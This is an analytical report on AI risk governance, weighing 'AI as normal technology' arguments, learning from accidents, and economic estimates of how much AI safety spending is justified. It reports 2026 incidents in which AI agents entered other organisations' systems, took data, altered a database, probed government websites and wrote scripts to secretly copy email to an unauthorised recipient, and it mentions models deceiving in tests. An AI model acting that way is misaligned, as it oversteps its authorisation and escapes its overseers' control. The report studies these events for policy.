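Narayanan and Kapoor's second claim is that developers can control AI with ordinary engineering. They expect AI to far outperform people in only a few areas, such as chess, where speed of calculation matters. Elsewhere, they think a person working with AI will do about as well as AI alone. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, developers can keep control by giving each system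 access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making it stop automatically when something goes wrong, and making its actions reversible. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision, which companies would pay for because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be useful.

Many AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a system pursues something its developers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a system would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. However, a system might behave well in tests and misbehave once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering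 problem and say developers can use other AI systems to detect it.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It compares this risk to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. But the astronomers had seven years and knew which measurements would give the answer, whereas AI researchers don't know whether they will get an answer before developers build the systems that might be misaligned. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this category and five other parts of the essay, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

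Narayanan and Kapoor are more persuasive about competition between companies. Waymo, the most cautious of the main self-driving car companies, also became the most successful. Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit, in both cases partly because of poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also list older industries in which firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. Such regulation can take decades to arrive, as it did for steamboats, one of the industries they list.

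### Resilience instead of restriction

The essay's advice to governments assumes that experts will keep disagreeing about catastrophic risk. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can calculate them from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is neither a useful reference class nor a precise model for AI risk, so they reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on estimates of the chance of disaster.

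They also doubt that governments can compromise. Releasing powerful models widely helps people defend themselves against criminals and reduces the power of a few companies, but it would make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Restricting models to a few licensed developers has the opposite effects. The paper therefore recommends measures that help in either case, such as research on risks, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems.

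Many of these measures increase resilience, which is the ability to limit the damage from a shock, including one that nobody predicted. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, but a good email filter can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. A company with a backup that its AI agents cannot reach can restore its data after an attack, an agent's mistake or a fire. Resilience is the strongest part of the case for normal treatment because it doesn't require the company to predict which of these will happen.

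Kapoor and Narayanan defended this approach in 2026 against the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. The danger of misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They point out that computer worms once let teenagers bring down major websites, and that defenders recovered by finding and fixing flaws faster, without restricting access to computers.

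They argue that restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind. But a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used the time to fix their systems. They partly accept this when they discuss testing models before release. They think building resilience is better than restricting models, but they admit that the American government has done little to build it, and a government that does neither gets no protection.

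As a review in the legal journal Jotwell notes, the essay's objections to early regulation don't apply to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Four conditions for learning from accidents

Reactive safety needs accidents that are bounded, so that enough people and institutions survive to learn from them. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to its cause. And this has to happen while people can still change the technology. The earlier cases met these conditions to very different degrees:

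| Harm | Bounded? | Noticed? | Traceable to a cause? | Early enough to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | Yes | At once | Usually, though engineers took decades to understand boilers | Yes |
| Electrical fires | Mostly | At once | Often | Yes |
| Lead in petrol | No, it reached whole populations | After about 40 years | Only by comparing groups or old ice | Too late for millions |
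| Carbon dioxide from cars | No | Slowly | To fuel, but not to any one car | Only in part |
| Nuclear war | No | At once | Yes | No |

In 2026, several AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, which gave people a chance to test these conditions. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) reports that agents entered other organisations' systems, obtained a research organisation's nonpublic data and altered a database.

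The known damage was limited. In one case, agents took public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the commission found they had not reached anything confidential. But the extent of the damage depended on what these agents could do and which systems they reached, and both may change. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data.

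People did notice the incidents, though not always promptly. Agents had access to Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI didn't disclose what its agents had done on federal websites over the summer until late September. A gradual loss of control would be harder to spot. A United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control that September as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People could reach that situation by checking a system less carefully each year, with no single event to alarm them.

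Tracing the cause was even harder. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon reported it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company knew which agent was responsible but not why it wrote the scripts. It suspected a side effect of safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

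The economist Joshua Gans finds in a theoretical model that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Making them pay also requires identifying who caused the harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor say can be difficult. A car crash quickly damages the manufacturer's reputation, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to be like cars and others like social media.

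The incidents also weaken the argument that slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to come from using AI in the economy, not from developing it. Yet Carlson describes incidents during training or evaluation, before customers had adopted the systems. Slow adoption can't protect outsiders from a system that reaches them during a test. It is also unclear how much people can learn from small failures about systems that could overpower them, a question AI Impacts left open.

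### The cost of acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) gives the example of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A different design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet, but its designers had little reason to think about censorship then.

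Collingridge advised making choices that can easily be corrected if they turn out to be wrong. Fast progress makes this advice more urgent. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, because bad rules may be hard to remove and late ones may be useless. For example, a government can hire inspectors and require companies to report incidents before it decides what to prohibit.

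In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour an irreversible project too strongly if people will learn more about it later, because it ignores the value of keeping the choice open. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. If people leave it alone, they can still develop it next year, but once they develop it, they can't easily restore it.

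Publishing the weights of an AI model is similarly irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy. Suppose publication brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that the model is safe and brings a benefit of 50, and a 20% chance that it does harm of 150. At the end of the first year, researchers will learn whether the model is safe, even if the developer has not published it.

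| Choice | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) = 10 | 20 |
| Wait, then publish only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 40 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 10 | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 50 |

Waiting has twice the expected value of publishing now, because the developer gives up 10 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Publishing now still has a positive expected value, so a developer who didn't compare it with waiting would publish. If the developer could recall the model, publishing at once would be best. A company can therefore experiment more safely with a model that it runs on its own computers, because it can withdraw that model.

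The result depends on what people learn by waiting. If researchers learned nothing in the first year, waiting and then publishing would be worth only 10. Waiting is also not worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 7%, because the expected harm is then less than the benefit of 10 lost by waiting. The effects of delay can also be irreversible. If the model would have helped doctors save patients in the first year, those patients die, so the 10 must include the value of their lives.

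### How quickly to adopt a risky technology

Most real decisions allow something between full use and none. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but may prove harmful. In their model, each industry chooses between the old technology and the new one. If a disaster happens, the new technology starts doing damage in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries can't switch back.

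People become more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. Suppose they first think there is a 20% chance that the technology is heading for one, and that if it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10% a year. After 10 quiet years they should put the chance at about 8%, and after 20 years at about 3%. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and speed up once people are fairly sure that none is coming.

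An example with invented numbers applies the rule to one industry. The old technology produces 100 a year and grows by 1% a year, while the new one produces 120 and grows by 3%. After a disaster, the new technology does damage worth twice its output, and there is an even chance that the industry can't abandon it. If people discount the future at 5% a year, being stuck with the new technology costs 8,500 in today's money: 2,500 in lost output from the old technology and 6,000 in damage beyond what the new one still produces. Switching gains 20 a year, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that a disaster is coming is below 4.7%.

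If the new technology grows by 4% a year instead of 3%, the loss from being stuck is 14,500 and the threshold falls to 2.8%. So it can be right to adopt a more promising technology more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while most of the benefits lie far in the future and a short delay hardly reduces them. This holds only if the possible damage is large. In the early years, faster growth can also favour quicker adoption, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

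In the model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to how dangerous it is there. If governments can't do that, they could ban the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

In the model, people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries use the technology. This assumption is mainly for simplicity, but it strengthens the case for waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples suggest that people learn a lot from use. Epic's tool, for example, failed only when real hospitals used it. If so, the best policy includes early trials in places where a failure would do little harm. Gradual adoption still makes sense, but people would learn too little if no industry used the technology.

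### What should decide the comparison

Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, compared AI with four technologies whose rules people had suggested copying. He concluded that the right rules for AI depend on features of AI that may change, and that different kinds of AI may need different rules. Besides the features below, he considered how much people agree about the risks.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
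|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Vermeer counts genetic engineering as having no military use because he treats biological weapons separately, but the Soviet weapons programme used genetic methods. His answer for the internet describes its early years, when few people foresaw a danger to human safety.

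Vermeer thinks an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track. If AI poses little risk, governments could mostly leave standards to engineers, as they did with the internet. For the hardest case, AI that is both dangerous and easy to build, he suggests something closer to the rules for genetic engineering, which relied on agreement among researchers and trusted scientific bodies.

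His example of what to avoid is how the US government regulated encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. For about two decades the government classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. People who badly wanted it got it anyway, and American software companies lost business. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to those versions in radio systems for emergency services. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that a precaution can make people less safe.

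The most capable AI models probably resemble nuclear technology before a developer publishes their weights, and encryption afterwards. Training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count and restrict. After publication, governments have only software to control. Any rule that depends on physical control therefore has to apply before publication, and will work less well as training becomes cheaper.

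Vermeer also doubted that a pause in AI research could succeed without agreement about the risks. Researchers called for one in 2023, but developers ignored the call, including some who had signed it. He added that a serious incident might change this.

### How developers and governments responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 led developers to pause some training voluntarily. OpenAI halted some training after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had paused some of its own by early September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 25 September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, hours after disclosing what its agents had done on federal websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

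Governments did less. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI's dangers, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Europe and California passed their binding AI laws before the incidents.

These events can be read, reassuringly, as an example of how learning from accidents should work. The systems failed while the damage was still small, and companies stopped training within weeks, whereas Congress took 22 years after the first deadly steamboat explosion to pass even an ineffective law. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that owners would shut down and redesign a system that ignored the spirit of its instructions, and the companies did at least the first part.

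The case for worry rests more on what happened after two rounds of pauses, when the agent wrote the email scripts. This was a few weeks before OpenAI's disclosure in November, and the company couldn't fully explain it. A pause gives developers time, but they can't fix a fault reliably until they understand it, as boilermakers found with safety devices that failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets.

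The evidence up to December 2026 fits both readings. It shows that AI can produce warning accidents, which some people had doubted, and that developers will interrupt profitable work because of them, but not that developers can prevent the next one. Incident counts alone won't settle this, because companies may be running more agents each month. Researchers would need to know how often agents break their limits per hour of use and how serious each case is, just as historians needed passenger miles to learn whether steamboats were becoming safer.

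## How much spending the risk from AI would justify

Companies and governments have to decide how much to spend on AI safety before anyone knows whether accidents will give enough warning. The share of spending that went to safety in earlier technologies doesn't show how much is enough, so economists instead put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death and compare it with the cost of achieving them.

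### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This is not the amount that any one of them would accept in exchange for their life.

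Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains that economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for safety or by observing what they do. People buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and employers have to pay more for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount benefits that arrive later. At 7% a year, the highest rate in common use, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as one saved now.

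### Jones's short calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied this method to the risk that AI kills everyone. He assumes a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, people could pay $5,000 a year. This is nearly 6% of GDP per person, though Jones gives it as 5%. He counts only people already alive. The $100,000 is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk, so less is justified if money can remove only part of it.

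Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease that had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones argues that if people accepted a 4% loss for the smaller risk, a similar sacrifice for the larger one could be worthwhile.

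Jones doesn't want to rely too heavily on the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. In 2020, he and two other economists found that, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%, Americans should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths. The 4% was much less than that, so it is weak evidence that societies spend what the value of a statistical life implies.

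Two economists who commented on the paper saw other differences. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, while a country that makes AI safer also protects countries that paid nothing. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid-19 killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while it is less clear what an AI catastrophe would look like or what the money would buy. Lashkari still called the paper "admirably bold" and thought economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

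### How Jones's model works

The short calculation leaves out how well the spending works, so Jones built a model that includes it. One person stands for the whole population. This person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. A survivor enjoys a remaining life worth *V*, which the person discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. With *u*(*c*) as the satisfaction from consuming *c*, the person chooses *x* to maximise:

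*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition, which holds at the point where a small change in either direction no longer helps:

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is how much spending that dollar reduces the risk of death, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more on reducing the risk.

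Jones rearranges the condition to give the share of income, *s*, that should go to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure. He takes the risk as 1% and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and the 180 gives 1.8%. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least that share of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

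For more exact results he needed a formula for how spending cuts risk. If people spend a total of *z* years' worth of GDP, his formula amounts to:

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*z*]

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half. Spending one year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending gets it below 0.5%.

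With these numbers the model gives a best spending level of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk without spending is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
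| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People value a future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% | 0.56% |

A larger risk always justifies more spending, but when spending is very effective, it can make sense to spend less, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk that anyone can remove. It also isn't worth spending much when the money does little to reduce the risk.

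Optimal spending falls to zero when the risk is very small or spending barely reduces it. In the main case, this happens if ξ or φ is one fifth as large, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

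### A problem with the ten-year cost

These percentages are too high by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. By his short calculation, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000. The spending removes only a third of that risk, which is worth about $33,000, or about a quarter of what it costs.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs the cost against a value of life measured in single years of consumption, as though the spending lasted one year. The cost is therefore ten times too low in the main case. The same mistake affects the 1.8% figure, which should be a share of one year's income, paid once.

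After correcting for this, the risk has to be ten times larger to justify the same spending. This doesn't make the best spending ten times smaller at every level of risk. The 15.8% applies at a 10% risk, and the 8.3% at a 5% risk, the lower of the survey's medians. Below a risk of about 2.4%, the best spending in the model is zero unless spending reduces risk more effectively than in the main case. At a 1% risk, it is about 2% of GDP if spending one year's GDP could eliminate 99% of the removable risk. Most of the simulations with risks of up to 2% would probably give zero.

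Jones's broader claim is more robust than his percentages. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." One way to check this is to calculate how much a year's spending would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. The table assumes 340 million Americans, a value of $10 million per life and no discounting.

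| Spending in one year | Cut in the risk of death needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $1.8 billion, what the main AI safety donors expect to give in 2026 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 |
| $310 billion, 1% of GDP | 1 in 11,000 |
| $4.9 trillion, 15.8% of GDP | 1 in 700 |

The second row is the amount that Jones said, in an August 2025 talk, would be straightforward to justify. In his main case, spending $100 billion would cut the risk by only about 1 in 90,000, which is too little to justify the spending. But that case assumes that the first dollars reduce risk hardly more than later ones, even though the field is small and may not have funded its best ideas yet. The spending would be justified if it cut the risk by 1 in 34,000.

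Nobody knows how much the spending would reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that no one has measured how much protection safety research provides. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed each dollar would buy. The commenter also noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse. If some of them are right, part of the money increases the risk.

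### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Much of the earlier case for preventing human extinction rested on future generations, who may vastly outnumber people alive today. Shulman and Thornley accept that this argument persuades some people but think a democratic government can't use it, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on prevention than governments do now.

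They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, they put the risk at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is about 1%.

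Shulman and Thornley then list measures that the American government could fund for ten years at a cost of less than $400 billion. They expect these to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that cut follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points, which is five ninths of 0.1.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
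3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, even though nearly every assumption is cautious. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. With the main official estimate of the value of a life, a discount rate of 3% and a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

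The calculation is less informative about AI than it looks, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion over the decade, less than the main donors would give in six years at the rate they expect for 2026. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI. On their cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a modest requirement, but meeting it would justify spending a billion dollars a year, which is far less than 1% of GDP.

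They also expect returns to fall steeply, partly because safeguards overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever comes first cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but the other then cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Later spending on AI safety could lose value in the same way if better testing and security prevent some of the same accidents.

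### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Critics can fairly say that these calculations give invented numbers a false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe for this reason. Lashkari doubts the survey of researchers because the framing of a question affects the answers. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on the answers to an earlier survey. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) disputes the assumption that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people.

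Simulations don't solve this problem. Jones chose the upper limits on risk in his, and his average more than doubles when he raises the limit from 2% to 10%.

Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates needn't be accurate, because spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This argument works well for small programmes. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% can still support spending $10 billion if it removes about one sixty-fifth of that risk. The same person could not support spending 1% of GDP for ten years, because that would have to remove 0.09 percentage points, or nearly the whole risk. Disagreement about probabilities therefore matters much more for Jones's conclusion than for Shulman and Thornley's.

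Lashkari suggests two changes to the method. A government that can't settle on one probability could consider a range of plausible ones and choose the policy that does best in the worst case. This usually favours caution, though the spending may also be useless in the worst case. He also points to Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which people learn about the danger as they go. A government that expects to learn doesn't need to fix its budget for a decade. It could begin with the programmes most likely to be worth the money and expand them if research shows that they work.

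### The cost of delaying AI's benefits

Safety work can slow AI down, which would delay any gains in wealth or health that AI would bring. In 2024, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the case where it falls most slowly, they should accept a risk of about one in three, but if it falls much faster, they should accept 2% or less.

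According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Jones found that the acceptable risk rises from 4% to 25% or more if AI halves the death rate. People who are already comfortable still want more years, and someone who might die of cancer or of an AI catastrophe cares mainly about their total risk of dying.

About 3 million Americans die each year, a little under 1% of the population. If advanced AI would halve that number, then in each year of delay about 1.5 million people would die whom AI would have saved. By this rough estimate, a year of delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly half a percentage point to save as many lives. Delay would look better if we compared years of life instead, because most people who die in a given year are old. The estimate also assumes that AI would halve death rates as soon as it arrived, although new treatments usually need years of trials.

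Jones's model doesn't rule out pauses either. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post, extends the model and estimates the best length for a pause. Its first results contained a programming error, which the author corrected in August 2025. The corrected results show that some pause is worthwhile under certain assumptions.

More safety research doesn't have to delay AI if the computing power for it is taken from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research into more capable systems. In one scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 25% at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 14%. The new systems still arrive on their original dates, but until then customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received.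 These numbers depend on guesses about how well safety research works, but they show that more of it may mean slower or more expensive chatbots for a year or two, with no delay to new medicines.

### Whether the field could absorb the money

One per cent of American GDP is about $310 billion a year, which would pay for 310,000 safety researchers if each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. Nobody could hire and train that many researchers quickly, and a rush to spend would probably fund a lot of poor work. Even if the main donors doubled their giving every year from the $1.8 billion they expect for 2026, it would take more than seven years to reach $310 billion, which is most of the decade in Jones's main case.

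Besides hiring, the money could pay for computing power, which is expensive and which companies can redirect within days. American companies' capital spending on AI should exceed $600 billion in 2026, so safety research could in principle use sums on the scale Jones has in mind. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. But safety researchers would still have to think of experiments worth running, and extra chips help less with that.

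Society can also spend by giving up output. During the pandemic in 2020, people stayed at home and produced less, giving up 4% of GDP. If governments slowed AI development and the economy grew less as a result, the loss would count as spending in Jones's sense, and the field's capacity to absorb money would not limit it.

Joshua Gans doesn't expect this to happen. In *i think we will be ok*, he writes that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, but that people won't do it because AI is too valuable. This is a prediction about politics and doesn't show that a slowdown would cost more than it is worth. The companies' pauses in 2026 also suggest that he was too pessimistic about short interruptions, though those pauses lasted weeks and cost far less than 1% of GDP.

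The shortage of researchers is therefore a good argument against suddenly raising grants to hundreds of billions, but a weak argument against raising them steadily, especially if some of the money goes to training people and measuring which safety work reduces risk.

### Road deaths as a check

Applying the same rule to road deaths, a familiar danger, shows whether it gives sensible answers. The calculation here is this report's own, not a published estimate. Shulman and Thornley give an average of about 41,000 road deaths a year in the United States. At $10 million per death, preventing all of them would justify spending up to $410 billion a year, which is about 1.3% of GDP or $1,200 a person. A programme that prevented a tenth of the deaths would justify up to $41 billion a year.

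These figures are large but not absurd, so the rule passes this first check. The risk of dying on the road is also similar in kind to the one Jones considers. An American's chance of dying this way over ten years is about 0.12%, so a 1% risk from AI over the same period would be about eight times as large.

Road safety also shows why spending can be far below the value of the harm it prevents. The American safety agency estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 30,457 lives in 2007, worth about $305 billion. Americans bought roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks that year, so the benefit was about $19,000 per vehicle. Seat belts, airbags and stronger doors cost far less than that, and it would have been foolish to spend more just to match the benefit.

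In information security, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that a firm should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects from a breach, and often much less, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The result depends on assumptions about how quickly the returns on spending fall, but Jones's formula for spending and risk stays within the same limit when the cost includes all ten years. For a 1% risk of death over 20 years, the limit would lower the ceiling from $5,000 per person per year to about $1,850, or roughly 2% of GDP.

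### Whether past spending matched expected harm

Safety spending has rarely come close to the expected harm, and has sometimes been far below it. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad happen about once a century, so the expected harm was about $160 billion a year. The government spent around $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, less than 2% of that, and has not spent much more since.

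Chevalier looked for a closer match to AI and chose asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on learning to find and deflect them, and that this lowered each American's risk of death over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. The spending therefore saved about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones uses a value of $7.5 million for a life ten years from now.

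Some societies may have spent too much on safety. Certain reactor rules probably cost more than they were worth, and part of the $300 billion spent on Y2K repairs was wasted. The rules and the repairs both followed intense public attention, which pandemics and asteroids rarely received in advance.

Chevalier gives two possible explanations for the low spending on asteroids. People may value humanity's survival at less than the sum of individual lives, in which case Jones's rule sets spending too high. Or they may value it highly but fail to press for spending because they can't judge small probabilities. She cites a survey in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, which favours the second explanation. Free-riding also keeps spending low, because only the United States and Europe spend much on asteroids and other countries share the protection. Jones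 thinks AI companies face a similar problem, in that each may keep racing because slowing down alone wouldn't stop the others. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research.

Another, less troubling explanation is that finding and deflecting asteroids was cheap. In that case $750,000 a life was a bargain, and more money might have achieved little, whereas Chevalier assumed that each further dollar would work as well as the first. To show that a society spent too little, one has to find something it could have bought for less than $10 million a life and didn't. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics, where the shortfall looks like a mistake. Their measures would cost less than $32 billion a year, and would be worth it if they lowered the yearly chance of another Covid-19 from 1% to 0.8%.

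The rule fails if people apply it to every danger at once. At $10 million per life, preventing the roughly 3 million American deaths a year would be worth $30 trillion, almost all of GDP. Economists measure the value of a statistical life from risks of about one in 10,000, which people avoid by giving up small luxuries. To avoid a risk 100 times larger, people would have to give up things they need, and would probably offer less than 100 times as much. Jones's model allows for this by making each additional dollar harder to give up.

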